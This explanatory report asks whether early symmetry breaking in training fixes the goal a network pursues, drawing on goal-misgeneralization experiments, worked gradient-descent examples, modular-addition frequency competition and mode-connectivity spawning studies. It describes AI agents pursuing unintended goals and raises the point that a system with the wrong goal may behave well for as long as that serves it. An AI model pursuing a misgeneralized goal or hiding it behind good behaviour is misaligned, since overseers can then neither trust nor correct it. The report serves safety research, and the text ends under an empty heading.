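# Whether early symmetry breaking in training settles what a network ends up pursuing

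## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network does well on its training data. Many settings of the weights would usually do equally well, and small differences in the first steps can decide which one training reaches. Symmetry breaking is the move from a state that favours none of these equivalent solutions to one of them. For AI safety, the open question is whether that early choice also settles what the network pursues in situations unlike its training.

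Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner of every training maze, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" call for the same route and earn the same reward, so training does not distinguish between them. If the cheese is then moved and the mouse runs skilfully to the empty corner, its goal has misgeneralized. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and distinguished this failure from incompetence, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

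Suppose one training run produces a mouse that seeks cheese, and another, identical except for its random initialization, produces a mouse that seeks corners. When did the two runs diverge, and could anyone have detected the difference at the time?

### How a network trains

A network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network in 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* takes in the 784 pixel values of a picture and is meant to recognise the handwritten digit it shows. A loss function turns the network's errors on such examples into a single number, which is lower when the network performs better. Boston University's *Neural Networks I* describes training as the search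 for weights that minimise this number.

Gradient descent carries out the search. At each step, the algorithm computes how fast the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves that weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 1.0, the loss rises at a rate of 2 as the weight grows, and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 1.0 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. Each step normally uses only a small batch of the data, so the order of the examples affects the path the weights take. The mouse learns from rewards instead of labelled answers, but the method is much the same. The algorithm computes a loss from the rewards the mouse has collected, and lowering that loss makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

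A seed is the number that fixes a run's controlled randomness, usually its initial weights and the order of its data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in the run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs with different seeds at each of five sizes of small language model, with 154 checkpoints per run, from the untrained initial weights to step 143,000. Apart from two runs that became unstable, average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, but individual answers depended on it much more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between differently seeded models settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two runs can therefore have similar average accuracy but answer many questions differently, though such differences are much narrower than a difference in goals.

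A seed's two components, initial weights and data order, can also be varied separately. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared small models that differed only in initial weights with models that differed only in data order. The contribution of each kind of text at each stage of training followed the same broad pattern in both groups, with a hint that data order made slightly more difference.

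### Swapping two neurons

The simplest example of several equally good solutions is a network with a single input *x* and two hidden ReLU neurons, which sit between the input and the output. One neuron multiplies *x* by 1 and passes its result to the output with weight 3. The other multiplies *x* by −1 and passes its result to the output with weight 5. At *x* = 2 the neurons produce 2 and 0, so the output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 6. At *x* = −2 they produce 0 and 2, so the output is 10. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives another equally good solution.

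| Network | Upper neuron: weight in, weight out | Lower neuron: weight in, weight out | Output at *x* = 2 | Output at *x* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | −1, 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Swapped | −1, 5 | 1, 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Halfway between | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The original and swapped networks give the same output for every input. But their four weights put them at different points in weight space, a distance of 4 apart, and the network midway between them outputs zero for every input. *Model Merging* (2026) describes such swaps as a major reason independently trained networks look isolated in weight space, even when they have learned the same function.

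A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs the same on every input. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, is one example. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! orderings, which is 2 for two neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. The counts multiply across layers, so two layers of ten neurons allow about 13 trillion arrangements of the same function. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the outputs the same, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for every hidden neuron. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a similar symmetry in transformers, the design behind most language models, where blocks called attention heads can be reordered.

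A training run has to end up at one of these arrangements, and the seed helps decide which. The choice affects the weights, but nobody could detect it from the network's behaviour.

### Three things "equivalent" can mean

People use the phrase "equivalent goal representations" for at least three different situations, which makes it easy to mistake this kind of choice for a choice between goals.

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, as the original and swapped networks above do. They behave the same in every maze, whether or not it was used in training. So if only the ordering of the neurons is fixed early in a training run, nothing about the network's goals has been settled yet.

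Two networks may instead share a goal, loosely speaking, but detect it through different features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. An agent that recognised the line by its colour would score the same in training as one that recognised it by its shape. When the researchers then offered their agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Reliance on different features can also be reflected in the weights. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which networks not connected by a straight low-loss path used different attributes of their inputs.

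Finally, two networks may have training-equivalent goals, which call for the same behaviour on all the training data but different behaviour elsewhere. Cheese and corner are such a pair. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both under every distribution of situations used in training. In the paper's example, an AI learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct from labels supplied by a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit those labels equally well, but they call for different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch.

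The distinction between a different feature and a different goal is not sharp. The colour-guided agent could also be described as having yellow things as its goal. A rough test is whether better perception would help. It would help an agent that mistakes a gem for the line, but not a corner-seeking mouse that can see the cheese and still runs past it. The ambiguity matters little here, because both kinds of difference can change behaviour in new situations, while merely reordering neurons cannot.

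The theory of symmetry allows for this distinction. Zhao, Walters and Yu give a strict definition, under which a change of weights leaves the outputs the same on every input. They also give looser ones, under which the change preserves the output only on a certain batch of data, or the average loss only over a certain distribution. The looser definitions guarantee nothing about other data. Training-equivalent goals can exist only where networks agree on the training data but not on all data.

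A distinguishing test is a situation outside the training data in which training-equivalent goals require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a similar idea for mazes. A maze fails to distinguish if every policy that is optimal for the corner is also optimal for the cheese. It possibly distinguishes if some policy that is optimal for the corner falls short of the best achievable cheese reward by more than a chosen margin. Moving the cheese is usually enough to distinguish the goals, but not when the only route to the corner runs over the cheese, because a corner-seeking mouse then reaches the cheese anyway. The goals also don't have to be perfectly equivalent in training. If distinguishing mazes are rare enough, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses so little reward that it still counts as nearly optimal.

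We can't tell from any of this which goal a network will learn. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may return an agent with the wrong goal if it may return any agent that is optimal in training and the environment is ambiguous between two goals that diverge badly elsewhere. They show only that this is possible, and they assume that the method doesn't favour any of the optimal agents, which may not be true of gradient descent. Gradient descent might favour the corner on every seed, or the corner on some seeds and the cheese on others. Early symmetry breaking could determine the goal only in the second case.

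### What it means to pursue a goal

To make "pursues" testable, this report says that a network pursues a goal to the extent that, on distinguishing tests it handles competently, it acts as that goal requires and not as rival goals require. The tests must be ones it handles competently because a mouse stuck against a wall gives no evidence about whether it pursues cheese or corners. Langosco and colleagues build this condition into their formal definition by comparing two hypotheses about an agent's path, that the agent is optimising some reward or that it is following a fixed policy with no aim. They call the behaviour goal misgeneralization only if the first hypothesis predicts the path better and the intended reward is low.

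Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measure preferences in this behavioural way. They train agents to reach a particular coloured shape, then place them in new mazes with two objects and record which one they reach first, over 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs. Training does not guarantee that these choices will be consistent with one another. To test whether they are, Brown and Young give each object a score and assume that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores, by the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining ones. This consistency supports talking about what an agent pursues, which would have meant little if the choices had followed no clear pattern.

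A behavioural definition leaves open what happens inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes with the cheese always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One label per network may therefore be too coarse, and a fair test has to report rates over many mazes. The researchers also found eleven internal channels that track the position of the cheese. Raising a single value in one of them often sent the mouse to a location the researchers chose. A network can therefore represent the cheese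 even in mazes where it goes to the corner instead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for looking inside a system as well as at its behaviour. Consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that serves the goal. They decoded a rough map of a grid, including the agent and its target, from the internal activity of a language model navigating it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement of goals is objective, whether it uses behaviour or internal activity. A mouse looking for cheese in a maze might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze has no cheese, wandering about is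 as good a strategy for reaching it as any other.

That objection seems right against any claim to have found a network's one true goal, but it has much less force against a comparison. Whatever "wanting" turns out to be, two networks from different training runs differ in a way that matters if, given the same mazes and the same short list of rival goals, one heads for the cheese and the other for the corner.

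### The argument in five premises

The claim that early symmetry breaking settles what a network ends up pursuing breaks down into five parts.

1. Training starts undecided. At the outset, more than one training-equivalent goal is a live outcome.
2. Training commits early. From some early checkpoint onwards, copies of the network that continue with different random noise nearly all arrive at the same goal.
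3. The alternatives differ in goal, and not only in the arrangement of the weights.
4. The commitment lasts through the rest of training, including later stages with new data or new rewards.
5. People can therefore read the outcome from an early checkpoint, or change it by stepping in early.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization on several seeds, which suggests that the network's design and the training mazes can determine the goal before the first step, in which case early training does not decide it. A network can also settle early in training on one of trillions of possible orderings of its neurons and behave exactly as it would have under any other. Or runs may diverge in their goals, but only late in training, long after the weights have settled into a general shape.

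Whether a commitment lasts is part of a wider dispute about path dependence, which is how much a network's final behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. Some researchers expect early structure to persist and shape what comes after, while others expect later training to overwrite it.

The practical conclusion does not automatically follow even if all the earlier claims are true. An early checkpoint of the mouse may bump into walls, so that no behavioural test reveals its goal even though the outcome is already fixed. Only inspecting the network's internals could help then. Timing is also a problem, because a forecast is reliable only after the goal is fixed, while a small nudge is most likely to work before then.

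## How a small difference at the start decides between equal solutions

When two solutions are equally good, the only thing that favours one over the other at the start of training may be a difference between weights far too small to notice in the network's output. Without any such difference, training can get stuck.

### Why identical neurons stay identical

Suppose we train the small network described earlier, with one input *x* and two hidden ReLU neurons, to output 6 at *x* = 2 and 10 at *x* = −2. Both neurons start with the same weights, 0.5 in and 0.5 out. At *x* = 2 each neuron produces 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the network outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is 5 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent raises each outgoing weight at a rate of 5 × 1 = 5 and each incoming weight at a rate of 5 × 0.5 × 2 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, all four weights move to 0.55. At *x* = −2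 both neurons produce 0, and small changes to their weights don't change that, so this example doesn't move the weights.

The neurons started equal and received equal updates, so they remain equal after this step and every later one. The pair learns to output 6 at *x* = 2 but still outputs 0 at *x* = −2 however long training lasts. Two neurons can fit both examples, but only if each fits a different one. Starting one of them with an incoming weight of −0.5 would solve the problem.

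Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, prove in general that if the weights start in a state that a parameter symmetry leaves unchanged, gradient descent keeps them in such a state. For example, swapping two identical neurons leaves the weights unchanged, so the neurons stay identical. The network then trains exactly as one with fewer weights would. The proof also covers training on small batches, because each example changes identical neurons in the same way, so shuffling the data can't separate them. Only the initial weights can create the first difference, which is why networks start from random weights and not from, say, all zeros.

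### Explicit and spontaneous symmetry breaking

Physicists distinguish explicit from spontaneous symmetry breaking, and *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) applies the same distinction to training. In explicit symmetry breaking, the objective changes so that the alternatives no longer score equally. In spontaneous symmetry breaking, the objective stays the same, but the system still settles into one of the alternatives. For example, if a ball sits on a ridge between two equally deep valleys, digging one valley deeper breaks the symmetry explicitly. If the valleys stay equally deep and a slight nudge sends the ball left, the symmetry breaks spontaneously.

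The claim that a random seed settles a network's goal is about spontaneous symmetry breaking, which leaves the symmetry of the loss intact. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) makes this point about neurons that develop specialised responses during training. Their specialisation resembles symmetry breaking, but swapping the specialised neurons afterwards would not change the network's outputs.

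The learning rule can also break a symmetry of the loss. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, studied networks with batch normalization, a component that rescales the signals passing through it to a standard spread. Doubling the weights just before it leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged but halves the gradient, so a step at the same learning rate turns the doubled weights only about a quarter as far. They trained two copies of an image classifier from starting weights that differed only in scale. The copies had the same loss at first and then followed different loss curves.

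*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) uses "symmetry breaking" in yet another sense, to mean changing a network's design so that fewer settings of the weights represent the same function. An engineer makes this change before training, and it has nothing to do with which solution a run reaches.

### Training as a series of jumps

Loss often falls in stages. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived this for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers. Even these simple networks show long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error.

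Ziyin and colleagues propose that symmetry explains the stages. A state with identical neurons is often a saddle point, where the loss is flat to first order but would fall if the weights moved in the right direction. Gradient descent can't leave an exactly symmetric state, and it leaves a nearly symmetric one slowly. They hypothesize that jumps between symmetry groups dominate training. The network loses a symmetry in some jumps, for example when two near-identical neurons become different, and regains one in others.

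To test this, Ziyin and colleagues trained a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" on 300 examples. Both networks had five layers of 64 neurons. The student's weights started near zero, so its neurons were nearly identical. The researchers sorted the first layer's neurons by the size of their weights and tracked the distance between each neuron and the next. They counted a symmetry as broken once a distance passed a threshold, which they set between 0.05 and 0.2. Over 50,000 steps, the loss fell quickly at about the times when distances crossed the threshold, and levelled off in between. They saw the same pattern after replacing the neurons' activation function with a square and with a sine.

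This timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish causation on its own. A network that starts with nearly identical neurons has to separate them to learn anything complicated, so the two events would tend to coincide under most theories. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry may not be enough without some other pressure, such as noise or a penalty on large weights. They also allow that some of the phenomena may not require symmetry, and that something more fundamental may lie behind it.

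Training can also restore broken symmetries, which could undo an early choice. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero, can make symmetric states preferable again, and so can the noise from training on small batches. In experiments with weight decay, Ziyin and colleagues found that student networks ended with more near-identical neurons when the data were noisier, the inputs were weaker or the teacher network was simpler. On this picture, a run breaks many symmetries at different times and may restore some of them later, so the outcome need not be settled at a single moment.

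### Two features that always agree

In the smallest case where a starting difference changes what a network does, the network has two inputs, *x* and *y*. Both always equal 1 in training, and the target output is 1, so the network could rely on *x*, on *y* or on any mixture of the two.

Each input has its own path of three layers, with one weight per layer, and the three weights along a path are equal. Call them *a* on the first path and *b* on the second. The output is then

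*a*³*x* + *b*³*y*,

and the remaining error, or residual, on the training data is *r* = 1 − *a*³ − *b*³. Take the loss to be half of *r*² and the steps of gradient descent to be very small. How fast each weight grows depends on the residual and on the product of the other two weights on its path, so

d*a*/d*t* = *ra*² and d*b*/d*t* = *rb*².

A larger weight grows faster, and much faster once it is well ahead. The reciprocals of the two weights both fall at rate *r*, since d(1/*a*)/d*t* = −(1/*a*²) × *ra*² = −*r* and the same holds for 1/*b*. The gap between the reciprocals therefore stays constant.

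Let *a* start at 0.010 and *b* at 0.009. Their reciprocals start at 100 and 111.1, so the gap between them is 11.1 throughout training. Training ends when *a*³ + *b*³ = 1. At that point 1/*a* is almost exactly 1, so 1/*b* is about 12.1, *b* is about 0.083, and *b*³ is about 0.0006. As the output grows from a tiny value to its full size, the share from feature *x* rises from 58% to 99.94%.

Depth produces this result. With two layers, the output is *a*²*x* + *b*²*y*, and the weights *a* and *b* grow at rates *ra* and *rb*. Both grow by the same percentage, so the ratio *a*/*b* stays at 10/9 throughout, and the final split between *x* and *y* is 100 to 81, or about 55 to 45. With four layers, *x* would end with more than 99.9999%.

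Outside its training data, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the three-layer network outputs 0.9994. If *a* had started at 0.009 and *b* at 0.010, it would output 0.0006. The two networks therefore differ by more than the order of their neurons, even though they give the same outputs on the training data. This makes exchanging *a* and *b* a symmetry only in the looser sense introduced earlier. Ersoy and colleagues call such symmetries contingent because they exist only while the task leaves some of the network's behavior undetermined. A single training example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 would break this one explicitly.

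### Early in loss, late in steps

The loss curve gives almost no sign of this contest while it is going on.

| Time | *a* | *b* | Share of output from *x* | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 58% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 65% | 99.998% |
| 80 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 79% | 99.97% |
| 89 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 89% | 99.84% |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.062 | 97% | 98.4% |
| 98.7 | 0.66 | 0.079 | 99.8% | 50% |
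| End | 1.00 | 0.083 | 99.94% | 0% |

At time 89, *x* contributes eight times as much as *y*, but the loss has fallen by less than 0.2%. The plateau before the loss drops lasts roughly 100 time units, or 1,000 steps at a step size of 0.1. It therefore takes nearly 900 steps for *x* to build this lead, which is early as measured by loss but late in the plateau as measured by steps. After the first tenth of the plateau, the share of *x* has risen only from 58% to about 59%.

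Nothing in the example is random, so the starting weights determine the winner, but the result becomes harder to overturn over time. At time 0, adding just over 0.001 to *b* would make *y* the winner. At time 89 it would take 0.045, and at time 98.7 about 0.58. In a real run, noise from the batches constantly causes changes of this kind. An outcome is settled, for practical purposes, once the gap is too large for the remaining noise to close.

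### When the data or the design outweighs the seed

Real features are seldom as perfectly matched as the two in this example. Suppose *y* equals 1.2 in training while *x* still equals 1. The growth rate of *b* is then 1.2*rb*², so 1/*b* falls 1.2 times as fast as 1/*a*. Although 1/*b* starts at 111.1 and 1/*a* at 100, 1/*b* gets close to zero first, and *y* ends with 99.8% of the output. The threshold is the ratio of these starting values, 111.1/100, so *y* ends with most of the output if its signal is more than about 11% stronger. If it is only 5% stronger, *x* still ends with 99.7%.

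That 11% is the ratio of the two starting weights. If a seed gave *x* three times the starting weight of *y*, only a signal about three times as strong could outweigh it. Ratios of that size aren't rare, since for two independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the larger is more than 2.4 times the size of the smaller half the time. The example shows how strong a signal must be to outweigh the seed, which depends on how widely the starting weights vary. It doesn't support a general rule that either the seed or the data decides the outcome.

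The network's design can also favor one solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, discuss paths of unequal depth, where the shallower path learns faster and ends up carrying the signal even from an equal start. If *x* had a two-layer path in the example and *y* a three-layer one, *a* would grow exponentially from 0.010 to about 1 in 5 time units, while *b* would need more than 100 on its own. Even a start ten times smaller would delay *x* by only 2 or 3 units. An imbalance like this could explain why Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization on several seeds.

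### What large steps and noise can undo

The calculation so far assumes extremely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice used it to study networks of parallel paths in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. Kim and Lee summarise the paper's result as "winner-takes-all" and show that large steps can reverse it.

Their argument depends on sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around a solution. If the step size is more than 2 divided by the sharpness, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and gradient descent can't settle there. By their formula, the solution in which *x* provides the whole output has a sharpness of 3 in the three-layer example, so it becomes unstable at step sizes above 2/3. An even split between *x* and *y* has a sharpness of about 2.4 and stays stable up to a step size of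 about 0.84. At step sizes between those two limits, *x* first pulls ahead just as before, because the loss is still gently curved when the weights are small. Then, as *x* nears its full share, the weights begin to oscillate, and the oscillations gradually shift part of the output to *y*. Kim and Lee observed this in simulations of 20-layer linear networks with two paths, and in a three-layer network with a nonlinear function between the layers.

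In the example, a step size of 0.1 is far too small for any of this to happen, and *x* keeps its lead. But Kim and Lee point out that practical training often uses steps large enough to reach the edge of stability. An early lead found under gradient flow may not last there, so results that assume gradient flow need checking at realistic step sizes.

Noise can also erase part of the starting point's effect. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, *u* and *v*, to reproduce that input from noisy examples. Any pair with *uv* = 1 is equally good, including 2 and 0.5. Gradient flow would stop at the first such pair it reached, so the exact starting point would permanently affect the result. Ordinary training with small batches instead reached the curve of good pairs quickly and then drifted along it to one of two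 points, *u* = *v* = 1 or *u* = *v* = −1.

Runs move to the two end points because the noise is weaker there. On the curve, the average squared size of the gradient from a single example is 4(*u*² + *v*²), which is 17 at the pair 2 and 0.5 and 8 at the end points. Training with finite, noisy steps acts roughly like adding a small penalty proportional to this quantity. The starting weights decided only which of the two mirror-image points a run reached, and both compute the same function.

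*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) draws the same contrast more generally: noisy finite steps can erase or rearrange structure from the initial weights that gradient flow might preserve. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a condition for the extra penalty to break a continuous symmetry, and symmetry under a pure rotation of the weights survives because it doesn't meet that condition. An early difference seems more likely to last if it is a choice between separate alternatives, such as a sign, than if it is a position along a continuous curve. Kim and Lee's result is a reason for caution about this distinction, since the choice between *x* and *y* looks like a choice between separate alternatives, but a continuous range of mixtures connects them.

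### Competing frequencies in modular addition

The two-feature network is too simple to support many conclusions about networks that learn their own features. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a richer case in which many possible features compete inside each neuron. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. In their main experiments *p* is 23, so 15 + 12 gives 27 − 23 = 4. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 possible pairs.

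Each neuron in this network has one incoming weight for each of the 23 numbers and one outgoing weight for each of the 23 possible answers. Plotted in order, either set of weights forms a curve that can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves, called Fourier features. These waves have 11 possible frequencies, from one to eleven full cycles across the 23 points. At the start, every neuron's weights mix all 11 frequencies. After training, each set of weights nearly follows a single wave. The incoming weight for the number *j* is close to *α* cos(2π*kj*/23 + *φ*), where *k* is the frequency, *α* the magnitude and *φ* the phase, or how far the wave is shifted. The outgoing weights form a wave of the same frequency, with magnitude *β* and phase *ψ*.

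Waves suit this task because they wrap around, as the remainders do. If a neuron adds the waves for the two inputs and squares the result, the square includes a wave in the sum of the inputs, with the phase doubled to 2*φ*. This wave points to the right answer if the outgoing phase *ψ* equals 2*φ*. He and colleagues found this doubling in the trained neurons. They call the distance between 2*φ* and *ψ* the misalignment, *D*.

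While all the weights are still tiny, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently of one another, at rates of approximately

d*α*/d*t* = 2*pαβ* cos *D* and d*β*/d*t* = *pα*² cos *D*.

The quantity *α*² − 2*β*² never changes, so as the weights grow, *α* settles at about 1.4 times *β*, and each then grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Larger weights therefore grow faster, and a modest head start turns into dominance, as it does under the same law in the three-layer example.

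A frequency's growth also depends on how well its phases are aligned. A well-aligned frequency has cos *D* close to 1 and grows at full speed, while one misaligned by more than 90 degrees shrinks at first. Misalignment falls over time, and faster when the magnitudes are larger. With 11 frequencies and random phases, the best-aligned frequency starts about 15 degrees out of line on average, and the second-best about 30. He et al. compare a frequency's initial magnitudes and misalignment to a lottery ticket. In their simulations, the winner usually started with comparatively large magnitudes and a small misalignment.

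The theorem covers only the effect of phase, because it assumes that all frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes. It shows that, with high probability, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. The evidence for the role of initial magnitude comes from simulations. The proof also replaces ReLU with squaring, uses the complete set of pairs, requires very small starting weights and follows gradient flow instead of finite steps. In the experiments, ReLU networks behave similarly, except that small amounts of other frequencies also appear.

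He et al. also trained a network on only three quarters of the pairs, with strong weight decay. The network first memorised its training data but failed on pairs it had not seen in either order. By the end of that stage, at about step 2,200, a dominant frequency was emerging in each neuron, amid considerable noise. Weight decay later removed the other frequencies, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose towards 100%. Each neuron's preference for one frequency was therefore visible in the weights before the network could solve new sums.

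So the starting weights settle something specific about what each neuron learns, and this can be seen in the weights early. But every frequency that can win serves the same task. The 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies, with about 47 neurons for each, so a new seed mostly changes which neurons carry which frequency, which is close to reordering the neurons. A narrower network might miss some frequencies, which would make it less accurate. When He and colleagues constructed networks of 128 neurons by hand, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. But missing frequencies would only make the network worse at addition, without giving it a different goal. And when the training data include all 529 pairs, any two networks that have learned the task give the same answer to every sum.

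## When a training run settles into one region of the loss

In the modular addition network, a dominant frequency was emerging in each neuron before the network could solve new sums. In most networks, researchers can't directly observe this kind of competition between possible solutions, so they use another method to find when the outcome is settled. They copy a partly trained network, let the copies finish training separately, and check whether they end up in the same region of the loss. This requires a rule for what counts as the same region.

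### Barriers and basins

Two trained networks of the same design are two points in weight space. Averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other gives a third network, halfway between them, and other mixtures give the rest of the straight line. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on that line, above the weighted average of the losses at its ends. For sets of weights *A* and *B* with loss *L*, it is the largest value of

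*L*(*αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*) − *αL*(*A*) − (1 − *α*)*L*(*B*)

as *α*, the share of *A* in the mixture, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose *A* has a loss of 0.10, *B* has a loss of 0.30, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.00. The weighted average of the two losses at the midpoint is 0.20, so the loss there rises 0.80 above the average. If the rise is no larger anywhere else on the line, the barrier is 0.80. If the midpoint had a loss of 0.20, there would be no rise there.

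Linear mode connectivity means that two trained networks have almost no barrier between them, where a "mode" is a trained solution with low loss. A basin is a region of low loss whose members are all linearly connected.

Two networks can behave identically even when a loss barrier separates them. The original and swapped two-neuron networks behave identically, but the network halfway between them outputs 0 instead of 6 and 10. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over those two examples, the barrier is 34.

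A barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't rule out a curved path of low loss between them. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, built such paths between image classifiers trained from different seeds. They moved one network slightly towards the other, a layer at a time, and retrained it briefly after each move. With careful tuning, they kept the training loss below 0.006 along a whole path between two ResNet-18 classifiers, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network on the same data. They suggest that all the solutions ordinary training finds may belong to a single connected region, but they have no proof. Low training loss also doesn't guarantee that every network on a path works well on new images, and the test loss rose on some of their ResNet-18 paths.

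Two networks can be in different basins even though a winding low-loss path connects them. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight low-loss path usually connects two networks only if they shared the early part of their training or someone has realigned their neurons. Copying experiments measure how much early training they have to share.

### Copying a partly trained network

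A spawning experiment has five steps:

1. Train a network from random weights to some checkpoint, say step 2,000.
2. Make two identical copies.
3. Train both copies to the end with different noise, for example by showing them the data in different orders.
4. Measure the barrier between the finished copies.
5. Repeat from earlier and later checkpoints.

If copies trained from a checkpoint nearly always end in the same basin, the run's final basin was already settled at that checkpoint. The fourth step could instead compare the copies' goals. For the maze-running mouse, researchers could give the finished copies tests that distinguish between possible goals and see whether they all head for the cheese. This would show whether the goal was already settled at the checkpoint. The goal and the basin may be settled at different times.

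Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), first posted in 2019. They used image classifiers, and their noise came from the order of the data and random alterations to the pictures. They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, at 30 evenly spaced points on the line, and averaged it over nine combinations of initial weights and noise. They called a network stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

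| Network | Pictures | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies made at the very start of training ended far apart for every network except LeNet. On the line between the final weights of two such copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing.

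Copies made later have less training left in which to drift apart, which could produce this pattern by itself. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run whatever their starting checkpoint, and the results were indistinguishable. When a network becomes stable also depends on the measure. The table uses error on test pictures. On the training pictures, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any checkpoint they tried. "Early" fairly describes the smaller networks, but it fits less well for a network that needs a fifth of its training to become stable.

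Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, studied what else happens in a network around the time it commits to a region. Their main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The barrier between copies fell almost to zero if they separated after the first two or three epochs of a 200-epoch run. The network's response to small changes in its weights changed quickly until then, and slowly and steadily afterwards.

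Fort and colleagues also tested how much the network had learned by each point. They replaced it with a linear approximation, whose response to weight changes was fixed, and trained only that approximation from then on. An approximation made after three or four epochs had less than a third as many errors as one made at the start. To match the fully trained network, they had to wait until 15% to 45% of training was over. The network had therefore settled into a basin before it had finished learning the features it needed.

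Copies that ended in the same basin still disagreed about some test images, though less than copies in different basins did. The later they had separated, the closer they stayed. Settling in a basin narrows the range of possible final networks but still allows some differences in behaviour.

### Changing a single weight

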